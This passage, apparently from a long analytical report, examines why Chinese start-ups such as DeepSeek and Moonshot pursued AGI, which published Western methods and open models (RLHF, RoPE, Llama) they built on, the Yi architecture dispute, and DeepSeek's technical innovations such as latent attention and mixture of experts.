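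He was just as frank about following OpenAI, saying that DeepSeek would replicate GPT-4 while studying its mysteries. He expected both large companies and start-ups to have their own language models by the following year, because OpenAI was leading the way and the necessary papers and code were public.

By July 2024 he was talking more about China. He told Yu that for 30 years Chinese companies had waited at home for Moore's law to bring them better hardware every 18 months, and that they were now treating scaling laws the same way. They saw such progress as something that falls from the sky, though a largely Western technical community had worked for generations to produce it. He thought that China could afford to contribute and lacked only confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. He contrasted originality with imitation, and said that China would always be a follower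 unless its companies began to do original work.

He argued that a company that wanted AGI could not rely on borrowed designs, because it had to get more ability out of limited resources. He thought AGI might take two, five or ten years, and said that OpenAI was "not a god" and would not necessarily stay in front.

The third explanation comes from a leaked transcript of a DeepSeek meeting with investors, dated 20 May, which spread online in July 2026. The business site Huxiu, which published it in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), warned that software had transcribed the recording, that the text did not separate the speakers, and that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. The general content is probably genuine. A month before the leak, Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) reported that Liang had repeatedly told investors in May about his commitment to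 AGI. A Chinese newspaper also had its copy verified by an institution involved in the investment, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

In the transcript Liang calls restraint a strategy. He would give up some profit and market share if that made DeepSeek more likely to achieve AGI. When many new users arrived at the start of 2025, DeepSeek tried to serve them well but did not compete to keep them. It set its prices to recover the cost of hardware in ten months, although he thought it could double them and lose little demand. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) contrasted this restraint with the usual behaviour of technology founders.

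Liang also described a staircase to AGI. The stair for 2025 was models that reason step by step, and the stair for 2026 was agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Next would come continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training, followed by models that improve themselves and finally robots. In remarks collected in elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么* (2026), he promised that he would certainly achieve AGI if his team stayed together.

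Liang recalled parts of DeepSeek's start as more modest than they were. He told the investors that it had begun with little money, few chips and no reputation, but in 2023 Yu had cited a report that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 graphics chips, and High-Flyer was one of them. The reasons Liang gave also suited his listeners. He described a strategy to the investors, but had talked to Yu about curiosity and China's place in science. Still, he named AGI as the goal each time, including in 2023, when doing so made it harder to raise money.

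### Yang Zhilin's mixture

In a February 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, Yang said he wanted Moonshot to combine OpenAI's "technology idealism" with ByteDance's business philosophy. He admired OpenAI for settling on a direction by 2018 and investing in it for years. But he thought a company with no interest in commercial value would struggle to make a great product, and might even fail to reach AGI.

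Yang wanted a product with many users because they would supply data about people's preferences, which was especially scarce at a time when developers were also running short of training text. He expected improvement to eventually depend more on user data than on larger models, as he believed it already did at Midjourney, an American image-generation company. He therefore treated both AGI and the product as goals in themselves, whereas Liang called products a by-product of the work on AGI.

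Yang took the goal of AGI from OpenAI's example, but he also insisted that a real AGI company must make its own technical judgements. Moonshot's first was that models should be able to take in very long texts, so that a user's whole history with the assistant could shape its answers. He had decided on this by March 2023, when the company was founded.

### Which start-ups gave up

What companies did when training became expensive is a better guide to their commitment than the goals they announced. Wang Huiwen's company had hardly started when he withdrew for health reasons in June 2023 and Meituan bought it. Lee said in January 2025 that 01.AI would no longer train the very largest models, which he thought only big technology companies could afford, and the company began selling services built on DeepSeek's models. Baichuan concentrated on medicine and in 2025 built a medical model on top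 of one of Alibaba's.

Both start-ups in the table that gave up on AGI came from the 2023 rush, while the two that preceded ChatGPT kept going. That would make sense if some founders had joined because of the excitement. But with only seven companies, the pattern could easily be chance, and differences in funding explain much of it. DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it, and Moonshot raised more than $1 billion in a round led by Alibaba in early 2024. Lee's decision shows that he could not pay to pursue AGI, but he may have sincerely held the goal.

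### Where the goal came from

The simplest explanation is that the start-ups copied OpenAI. The timing fits, and Wang, Yang and Liang all used OpenAI as their example. Yang recalled that in 2017 and 2018 people in his field thought OpenAI was either crazy or a scam, and generally preferred to work at places like Google. OpenAI had been announcing its mission since 2015, but few of them took it seriously until OpenAI had results.

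A second possibility is that founders absorbed the goal from a research community they shared with Americans. This fits Yang best. He took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, worked at Google and Meta, and then contributed to both PanGu and Wu Dao. He said he had learned the most at Google, above all that researchers should not invent a new algorithm for a problem they can solve with scale. In his view, Google had the idea but split its effort among small groups and never organised one large project around it. So he could have learned to believe in scale without OpenAI, but he needed OpenAI's example to see what sort of organisation could act on that belief. Lee and Jiang had also spent years at American companies. Liang had not, and nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from abroad, so this explanation fits DeepSeek poorly, even though it is the start-up most closely identified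 with AGI.

The third possibility is that the goal had Chinese roots. CSET has made the fullest case for this. Its *China's Cognitive AI Research* interprets the 2017 national AI plan as an announcement that China intended to build AGI. It also searched Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 for supporting evidence, and found that most were about routine applications but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI.

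BIGAI is the best example. Zhu told state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. He avoided large language models in favour of what he calls "small data, big task", in which a system learns many skills from little data, as people do. He compared building ever larger language models to climbing Mount Everest when the aim is to reach the moon.

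*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) traces a related programme in Wuhan to May 2021, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". A second institute, with Zhu as its chief scientist, has since built a "social simulator" that models how a city's people behave. Its designers want AI to learn from contact with the world, or a close simulation of it, guided by values built in beforehand. The authorities would also use the simulator to manage the city, including by monitoring people's movements.

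These programmes began before ChatGPT and owe little to OpenAI's methods, but they are weaker evidence about the goal of AGI itself. The Wuhan platform's immediate purpose was to bring AI into local industry, which is closer to the looser meaning of the Chinese term. The programmes also had some American influence. Zhu had been a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and CSET counted about 30 leading scientists at BIGAI who had studied at American and British universities.

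Chinese scientists who do build language models share some of Zhu's doubts. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes Tang Jie, who thought that scaling could still go much further but that human-level AI would also need a body in the world. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's founder, listed large models, embodied systems and imitation of the brain as three paths to general AI. The Beijing city government's May 2023 plan for general AI devoted four items to large models and a fifth to "exploring new paths".

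The start-ups took little from this tradition. A commentary in Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) claimed that leading researchers were quietly abandoning scaling laws and that China was preparing for an era after language models. Eight days later, according to the transcript, Liang told his investors that he believed in scaling but lacked the computing power to find its limits. Robots were the last step in his plan, while Zhu would start with something like them. Zhu called the race to general AI "a struggle to control the narrative" in a speech translated in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

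China would therefore probably have had AGI projects without OpenAI, but they would have looked more like BIGAI, which is state-funded and skeptical of language models. OpenAI's example best explains why private companies pursued AGI through language models and why so many of them started within a few months of each other.

### The missing fear

OpenAI and Anthropic justified their existence partly by arguing that AGI could do enormous harm, so careful people should be the ones to develop it. DeepSeek did not adopt this argument. Its mission statement, as ChinaTalk noted, mentions only unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity, not safety. That omission proves little by itself, since Liang told investors that nobody had ever written down the company's real vision. But ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* observes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour investor meeting either.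 Liang did talk about goodwill towards the world and about making models that everyone could afford, which resembles OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity.

Yang sounded similarly unworried. When his interviewers raised Anthropic's work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, he answered that interpretability was fundamentally about trust, and that a model that never made things up would hardly need it. He treated alignment, or making a model behave as its developers intend, as a problem the right data would solve.

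Other Chinese AI leaders have taken the danger more seriously. At the Beijing panel in 2024, Zhang Hongjiang said he had heard that 95% of research spending on nuclear-plant equipment went on safety. He suggested that AI developers should spend 10% or 15%, because AI too "may also lead to human extinction". He and the other panellists had just worked with Western scientists to draft a statement on red lines for AI. Two months later, Zhipu signed international safety commitments in Seoul, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

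The Chinese government has a related concern and funds research on giving AI systems values, which Hannas and colleagues describe as a way both to make AI safe and to keep it in line with the state's needs. Zhang's case shows that a Chinese leader could both want AGI and fear it. But he was speaking as the founding chairman of a non-profit institute, and none of the start-ups said it was founded because of that fear.

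## Whose open models and published methods did Chinese labs build on?

Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI released a competitive language model, Yi-34B, in November 2023, less than a year after it was founded. It could move that fast because most of the methods it needed were already public. Alibaba had the same advantage when it built its first Qwen models that year, and its report on them details where the methods came from.

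### The parts of a 2023 model

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 1.8 billion to 14 billion parameters and cites a source for nearly every design choice. The table lists Qwen's main components. It also includes grouped-query attention, direct preference optimisation, Megatron and DeepSpeed, which appear in *Yi* (2024), 01.AI's report on its own models. The table's other addition is mixture of experts, which larger Chinese models such as Wu Dao used.

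| Component | What it does | Origin | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Lets each token draw information from other tokens | Google | 2017 |
| Pre-normalisation | Rescales the numbers entering each layer, which steadies training | Several groups | 2017–2020 |
| RMSNorm | Does this rescaling more cheaply | University of Edinburgh | 2019 |
| SwiGLU | Gated activation, in which one signal controls how much of another passes | Google | 2020 |
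| Rotary position encoding (RoPE) | Tells the model how far apart two tokens are | Zhuiyi Technology, China | 2021 |
| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory when a model is running | Google | 2023 |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the model for each token | Google (for language models) | 2017 |
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | University of Edinburgh | 2015 |
| Generative pretraining | Trains a transformer to predict the next token, then adapts it to tasks | OpenAI | 2018 |
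| AdamW | Decides how far to adjust each parameter | University of Freiburg | 2017 |
| Scaling laws | Predict how error falls with size, data and compute | OpenAI | 2020 |
| Chinchilla rule | Divides compute between parameters and data | DeepMind | 2022 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Trains a model on people's choices between outputs | OpenAI and DeepMind | 2017 |
| PPO | Adjusts a model in small steps towards higher rewards | OpenAI | 2017 |
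| InstructGPT method | Turns a language model into an assistant | OpenAI | 2022 |
| Preference-model pretraining | Gives the model that scores answers early practice on many comparisons | Anthropic | 2021 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Learns from people's choices without a separate scoring model | Stanford University | 2023 |
| ChatML | Marks who is speaking in a conversation | OpenAI | 2022 |
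| PyTorch | General software for building neural networks | Meta | 2017 |
| Megatron | Splits a model across many chips | Nvidia | 2019 |
| DeepSpeed | Saves memory by dividing the numbers AdamW stores among chips instead of copying them to each one | Microsoft | 2020 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention faster and with less memory | Stanford University | 2022 |

Google (including DeepMind) and OpenAI each originated five of the 22 components alone, and researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind developed RLHF together. Universities produced another five. Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Zhuiyi produced one each. Pre-normalisation has no single inventor. According to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Google's researchers used it in the original transformer, and the groups that later proposed it included Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia.

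The Chinese component, RoPE, solves a basic problem. A transformer compares a list of numbers from one token, called a query, with a list from another, called a key. The better they match, the more the first token draws on the second. This comparison takes no account of word order. RoPE therefore rotates each pair of numbers in the query and the key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query q is at position m, the key k is at position n, and R(a) means rotation by the angle a, then

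R(mθ)q · R(nθ)k = q · R((n − m)θ)k.

The result depends only on n − m, the distance between the tokens, and not on where in the text they occur.

RoPE is a Chinese idea that reached Alibaba through American models. EleutherAI helped to popularise it in the West, and Meta credited EleutherAI's GPT-Neo when it adopted RoPE for its Llama models. Bai and colleagues then justified Alibaba's use of RoPE by citing its success in Llama and Google's PaLM. RoPE is now nearly universal. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of modern transformers for language, images and 3D.

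Google's refinements mostly made transformers more efficient or slightly better. A running model stores keys and values for every earlier token. Grouped-query attention lets several query heads, the units that compare queries with keys, share one set of keys and values. Yi-34B has 56 query heads but only eight sets, so it stores a seventh as much as it otherwise would. SwiGLU uses three matrices of parameters in the feed-forward part of each layer, which used to have two. Llama and Qwen make that part two-thirds as wide to keep the total number of parameters the same.

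### Why the count is a poor measure of importance

Counting components gives the transformer and the ChatML chat format equal weight, but Alibaba could have quickly designed a different chat format. Bai and colleagues found that RMSNorm made their model more efficient without improving its performance, and EleutherAI describes the benefit of SwiGLU as slight.

The totals also depend on what counts as a separate component. Alibaba's team started from a list of tokens that OpenAI had published and added Chinese characters and words, for a total of about 152,000 tokens. OpenAI would be ahead of Google if its token list counted as a component, and behind if PPO counted as part of the InstructGPT method.

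Crediting one inventor for a method can be arbitrary. Google's SwiGLU adapted a gated design from researchers at Facebook, now Meta, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) cites the Facebook paper for SwiGLU instead of Google's. Mixture of experts dates from 1991. Developers acted on the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, but researchers at Baidu's laboratory in California had published similar regularities in 2017. Baidu did not use this early evidence to build a model like GPT-3, which suggests that a published result can have little effect until somebody spends heavily on applying it.

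A better test of a component's importance is how much worse the model would have been without it and how soon someone else would have produced a substitute. By that test, OpenAI's most important published method was probably the one for turning a language model into an assistant.

### How preference training reached China

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked different answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which answers they would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and OpenAI used PPO to adjust GPT-3 to earn higher scores.

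The reward model learns from pairs of answers by minimising

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where r is the score that it gives an answer and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the rejected answer scores higher, so training raises the scores of the kinds of answers that people chose.

On requests typical of OpenAI's customers, OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. InstructGPT's training therefore improved the answers more than the extra size did.

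The method came out of safety research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Shane Legg, published a version in 2017 that trained simulated robots and Atari players. OpenAI's alignment team ran the InstructGPT project because a model that predicts web pages has not learned to do what its user wants. The team was trying to make models more helpful, more truthful and less harmful, and the technique also made them much better products. This is the clearest case in the table of Chinese labs benefiting from work that another lab did for the sake of safety.

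Alibaba followed the method closely. Bai and colleagues cite both the 2017 paper and InstructGPT, and they trained a reward model and then used PPO. They took preference-model pretraining from Anthropic and tested their reward model on data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Stanford. Their own work included sorting prompts with about 6,600 tags so that training would cover many kinds of request. When annotators compared answers to 300 Chinese instructions, the version trained with human feedback clearly beat those that had only learned from examples, though it was worse than GPT-4.

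Yet 01.AI got good results without this last stage. According to its report, it made Yi's chat model by fine-tuning on fewer than 10,000 conversations that its engineers wrote and checked by hand. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, Yi-34B-Chat scored 1,110 in December 2023, just behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1,117. 01.AI partly credits LIMA, a project led by Meta researchers, for the idea of using a small set of excellent examples. Its training software also supported DPO, a Stanford simplification of RLHF that directly makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less so. By the end of 2023, Chinese developers could therefore choose among several ways to make an assistant, including OpenAI's.

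### Llama in China

Meta released Llama in February 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) credits GPT-3 for pre-normalisation, PaLM for SwiGLU and GPT-Neo for rotary encoding. Meta's own contribution was to combine such parts and train the resulting model for much longer than usual.

DeepMind's Chinchilla rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter to get the best model for a given amount of training compute. But a company with millions of users also has to pay to run the model, and smaller models are cheaper to run. Touvron and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama was still improving after 1 trillion tokens, or more than 140 per parameter. The 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size. Chinese developers adopted the same strategy of training on more tokens per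 parameter. 01.AI trained Yi-34B on about 90 tokens per parameter, and Alibaba trained the largest Qwen on more than 200.

Meta first offered Llama only to researchers, but the weights leaked within weeks. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) reports that the original licence prohibited commercial use, while Llama 2, released in July 2023, allowed it. Chinese developers could then reuse Llama in three ways, which saved them very different amounts of work.

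| What they reused | What it saved | What they still had to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Experiments to find a good architecture | Write or adapt the code, collect data and pay for all the training | Qwen |
| Design and code | The same experiments and some programming | Collect data and pay for all the training | Yi |
| Weights | Most of the cost of pretraining | Continue training on new data | Chinese-LLaMA |

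Chinese-LLaMA, an academic project from April 2023, shows why building on Meta's weights was attractive. Llama had learned mostly from English and split many Chinese characters into several tokens. The researchers added about 20,000 Chinese tokens and trained the existing model further on Chinese text, for a tiny fraction of what a new model would have cost. But the approach depended on what Meta had released, so no lab could use it to overtake Meta by much.

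Alibaba took Llama's design and trained its own model, Qwen, from scratch. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had adopted Llama's approach. Qwen's 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions have 32 and 40 layers, the same as Llama's two smallest versions. They also match those versions in width, attention heads, batch size and peak learning rate, which sets how quickly the parameters change. Some of these numbers were conventional by then, since a small version of GPT-3 also had 32 layers of the same width. Alibaba made modest changes, such as adding adjustable terms to attention, and used a vocabulary nearly five times as large as Llama's. It trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, compared with Llama's maximum of 1.4 trillion.

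DeepSeek also began by borrowing from Llama's design. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's first general model as having the same architecture as Llama, including its activations, normalisation and rotary encoding. DeepSeek's January 2024 report on the model acknowledged that the details largely followed Llama's. But DeepSeek changed the overall shape, giving its 67-billion-parameter version 95 layers where Llama 2's largest has 80, and trained its models from scratch. It replaced much of this design within months.

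Chinese labs that built on public designs still trailed the frontier. In the 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, Liang Wenfeng estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to their models' structure and training, and another factor of two to their models learning less from the same data. Copying Llama could not close this gap, because by then the leading American labs were keeping their best methods secret.

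Llama also had many users in China beyond the large labs. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese developers extensively adopted American open models. Llama's influence has since faded worldwide. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Llama was the base for 44% of new models adapted from leading open ones in August 2024, but only 11% in February 2026, when most were based on Qwen.

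### The dispute over Yi

01.AI's Yi-34B became the best-known case of Chinese borrowing from Llama because the company did not make the borrowing obvious. Within days of the model's release in November 2023, a developer who posts as ehartford pointed out on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, that Yi had exactly Llama's architecture except for two renamed tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights. The developer praised Yi and asked 01.AI to restore Llama's names so that existing tools would work with it.

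Richard Lin, who directed 01.AI's open-source work, agreed and apologised. He said the team had renamed parts of the code for its experiments and forgotten to change them back. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*, the company denied meaning to hide the model's source. It also told Chinese outlets that Yi's design followed the proven structure of GPT, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI large language model Yi used Meta's Llama architecture* (2023). This was loosely true, but it omitted Llama, the more direct source.

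Other users argued about Llama 2's licence, which prohibited using Meta's materials to improve other language models. One commenter thought the ban covered the code needed to run Yi in Llama's format. A participant who had worked on Hugging Face's version of the code replied that it was not subject to Meta's licence. In *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, JosephusCheung asked about the change of format and was told that Yi used Llama's architecture but was not a derivative of Llama.

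In February 2024 the *New York Times* reported that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology and trained the system with new data. Readers could easily take this to mean that the company had started from Meta's weights. EleutherAI replied that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face discussion. It argued that Meta had invented nothing in Llama 2's architecture and had published neither its training data nor its training software. 01.AI had to produce both itself. EleutherAI develops open models, so it has a stake in defending this sort of reuse, but its factual points are sound.

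In its own report, published two weeks after the newspaper article, 01.AI acknowledged that Yi's code was based on Llama's implementation but said it had pretrained the model from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. The model's dimensions support the claim about pretraining. Yi-34B represents each token with 7,168 numbers, while Llama's 33-billion-parameter version uses 6,656, and no Llama model that Meta had released matched Yi's shape. 01.AI therefore could not simply have loaded Meta's weights and continued training.

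Yi-34B was also more than a Chinese copy of Llama. It took less computation to train than Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter version, about 6.3 × 10²³ operations compared with 8.4 × 10²³ (estimated at six operations per parameter per token). Yet in 01.AI's tests it scored 76% to Llama 2's 70% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 84% to 53% on a Chinese equivalent. 01.AI credited its data, which it had heavily filtered and deduplicated. Yi was still much weaker than GPT-3.5 at programming.

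### What would remain without OpenAI and Anthropic

Until about 2022, OpenAI published many of its methods, including papers on the first three GPT models, its scaling laws, PPO and the InstructGPT method. It also released the weights of GPT-2. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company built it. OpenAI did not release the weights of another large language model until August 2025. By Lambert and Brand's count, Chinese open models had just overtaken American ones in total downloads. Anthropic published papers on training assistants and some of its human preference data, but kept the weights of its Claude models private.

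If neither company had existed, Chinese labs would have lost six of the 22 components and perhaps RLHF, to which DeepMind also contributed. Several of these would have been easy to replace. In early 2018, before OpenAI published GPT, Google researchers trained a transformer to write Wikipedia-style articles by predicting one token at a time. DeepMind also studied scaling, although its Chinchilla work set out to correct OpenAI's results and might not have happened as soon without them. PPO was helpful but not essential. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes training the first four versions of its chat model with human feedback but without PPO, by generating many answers and fine-tuning on those the reward model scored highest.

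Preference training would have been the greatest loss. Google had its own method, FLAN, which fine-tuned a model on many existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues compared the two by training GPT-3 on FLAN's data. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a baseline model 73% of the time, but preferred the FLAN version's answers to those of the same baseline only 30% of the time. The comparison favoured OpenAI, since the prompts came from its own customers and the judges were its own contractors. Still, it suggests that Google's published approach would have produced a noticeably worse assistant. DeepMind's work might have been a replacement, because in September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. If DeepMind's work is not counted as Google's, there is no obvious replacement.

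Llama 2 also built on work from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's researchers trained its reward model using the formula from OpenAI's InstructGPT, with an added term for how strongly people preferred one answer. They used 1.4 million comparisons of their own, along with public datasets that included more than 350,000 from OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese lab that learned from Llama 2 how to make chatbots therefore also learned partly from these safety-motivated labs, even if it cited only Meta.

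### Would Meta have released Llama anyway?

Google and Meta could have supplied most of the components for Qwen, but that would have been less useful if Meta had never given Llama away, and Meta may have done so only because it was competing with OpenAI. The timing gives some support to this explanation, since Meta trained Llama between December 2022 and February 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Touvron and colleagues introduced Llama 2 by complaining that no open model could replace closed products such as ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Without those products, Meta would have had much less reason to pay for a polished chatbot and let other companies use it commercially.

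The original Llama is harder to explain as a response to ChatGPT. The Wikipedia text in its training data dates from June to August 2022, so Meta was probably preparing the data before ChatGPT existed. Meta had already shared the weights of OPT, its replication of GPT-3, in May 2022. Google's work could also have prompted Llama, since the Llama paper compares the model with PaLM and Chinchilla as well as GPT-3, and starts from Chinchilla's scaling laws.

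But OPT would not have existed without GPT-3, and the same is true of most of the alternatives to Llama. EleutherAI formed in 2020 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. A year before Llama, Black, Biderman and colleagues presented in *GPT-NeoX-20B* what they believed was the largest dense model of its kind with public weights. The international BLOOM project and GLM-130B were also attempts to give the public a model like GPT-3. Without OpenAI, Google would have been the surest source of open weights, since it had released BERT and T5 before GPT-3 appeared. Chinese labs had already shown with ERNIE and CPM-2 that they could build on such models.

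The supply of published methods depended much less on OpenAI than the supply of large open models did, and the methods mattered more than the models to the leading Chinese labs. Alibaba, 01.AI and DeepSeek did not use Llama's weights for their main models. Without Llama, they would have spent more time on design experiments but paid about the same for pretraining. Tsinghua and Zhipu had trained GLM-130B six months before Llama came out. Touvron and colleagues judged GLM-130B less capable than Chinchilla or the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, and Llama probably helped later labs do better. Smaller developers, who could not afford to pretrain a model, would have lost far more without Llama.

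## What did DeepSeek invent?

By May 2024 DeepSeek had replaced most of the design it first borrowed from Llama. It has since published detailed reports on its main models, so outsiders can trace where most of its ideas came from and check many of its figures.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | Latent attention, many small experts |
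| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | Balancing by bias, multi-token prediction, 8-bit training |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Continued from V3.1 | Sparse attention |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 (preview) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | Compressed attention, constrained hyper-connections |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 45 trillion | Stored memory shared between layers |

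### Latent attention

To write each token, a model matches the current token's query against the keys of all the earlier tokens and draws on their values, the information they pass on. The earlier keys and values don't change, so developers store them in a KV cache instead of recalculating them. But the cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to write the next one. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that reading from memory then limits speed more than arithmetic does.

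V3 has 128 attention heads, with keys and values of 128 numbers each. With ordinary attention it would have to store

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers

for each token in each layer. Multi-head latent attention stores one short vector instead and derives every head's keys and values from it. If h is the list of numbers that represents a token in a given layer, then

c = W_down h,
key for head i = W_key,i c,
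value for head i = W_value,i c.

In V3, h has 7,168 numbers and c has 512. Training adjusts the W matrices along with the rest of the model, so the compression adapts to the information the heads use.

The model can also avoid rebuilding the keys, because

query · (W_key,i c) = (W_key,iᵀ query) · c.

The model transforms the current query once and compares it directly with the stored vectors. Rotary position encoding would prevent this, because it rotates each key by a different angle. DeepSeek therefore encodes position in a separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share.

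Latent attention therefore stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer, or 1.8% of the 32,768 needed without it. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), an outside comparison of memory-saving methods, gives the same 576 for V2. The range of 5% to 13% in ChinaTalk's translation of an interview with Liang Wenfeng is too high for models of this shape. Over V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, latent attention needs about 70 kilobytes per token instead of 4 megabytes. A text of 128,000 tokens, about the longest V3 accepts, takes up 9 gigabytes instead of 512 gigabytes. Each of the Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek used has 80 gigabytes of memory.

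But Google had already found ways to shrink the cache. In 2019 Google's Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which all heads share one key and one value. At V3's dimensions this would store 256 numbers. Grouped-query attention, also from Google, commonly stores eight sets of keys and values, or 2,048 numbers. DeepSeek's method needs 3.6 times less memory than grouped-query attention. It needs more than Shazeer's method, but each head still gets its own keys and values, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its performance as comparable to that of ordinary attention. Zhao and colleagues call Google's two methods an inspiration for this kind of work.

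### Many small experts

Google's mixture-of-experts models usually sent each token to one or two large experts. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) identified two weaknesses in this design. With only 8 or 16 experts, each had to learn many unrelated things, and several would learn the same common knowledge.

Their first change was to split the experts. Suppose a layer has 16 experts and uses two for each token, which allows 120 possible pairs. If developers cut every expert into four, they can use eight of the 64 pieces for the same amount of computation, and there are now about 4.4 billion combinations. The second change was to set aside some shared experts that process every token, so that the others need not duplicate common knowledge. If u is a token's representation, the layer computes

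output = u + Σ shared experts(u) + Σ gᵢ × chosen expertᵢ(u),

where gᵢ is the weight the model gives to each chosen expert.

In DeepSeek's own tests, a model with 2 billion parameters matched one built on Google's GShard design that had 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation, and a version with 16 billion parameters performed about as well as Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model with about 40% of the computation. GShard was more than three years old by then. Dai and colleagues credit a 2022 Microsoft paper with the prototype of the shared expert. In most layers, V3 uses one shared expert and eight of 256 others, so it uses only 5.5% of its parameters for each token.

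A mixture of experts can fail if the router, the part that assigns tokens, sends most of them to a few favourites. The other experts then learn little, and the chips that hold the busy ones slow everything down. Google's usual remedy adds a penalty to the training objective. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) writes it as

loss = task loss + λ × n × Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ evens out the work, but it can also make the model worse at predicting text.

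DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias, bᵢ. The router picks the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ measures how well the expert suits the token. After each training step, bᵢ falls by 0.001 if the expert received too many tokens and rises by 0.001 if it received too few. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, not how much each one contributes to the output. Google researchers had balanced experts without a penalty in 2022 by giving each expert its highest-scoring tokens, but that requires comparing tokens with later ones, which don't exist yet when a model is generating text.

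*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) found that the bias worked better than the penalty in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. DeepSeek repeated the comparison with a model of 229 billion parameters before using the method in V3. Replacing the penalty with the bias raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5, and on the programming test HumanEval from 40.2 to 46.3. It lowered the score on MMLU's exam questions from 68.3 to 67.2.

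A further experiment in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* suggests that the gains came mainly from letting experts specialise in particular kinds of text, and that the bias is just one convenient way to allow this. The old penalty balanced the experts within each text. When DeepSeek applied a penalty across a whole batch of texts instead, a 1-billion-parameter model reached the same error as with the bias, 2.253, compared with 2.258 for the old penalty. V3 still used a very small penalty within each text, although the method is called "auxiliary-loss-free".

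### Multi-token prediction and 8-bit training

V3 learned to predict the token after next as well as the next one. Researchers at Meta had proposed something similar earlier in 2024, with separate outputs that predict several tokens in parallel. DeepSeek made the predictions in sequence, so that the second one takes the first token into account. During training,

loss = next-token loss + λ × second-token loss,

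with λ at 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 after that. In a test on another model of 229 billion parameters, this raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 but lowered MMLU from 67.5 to 66.6.

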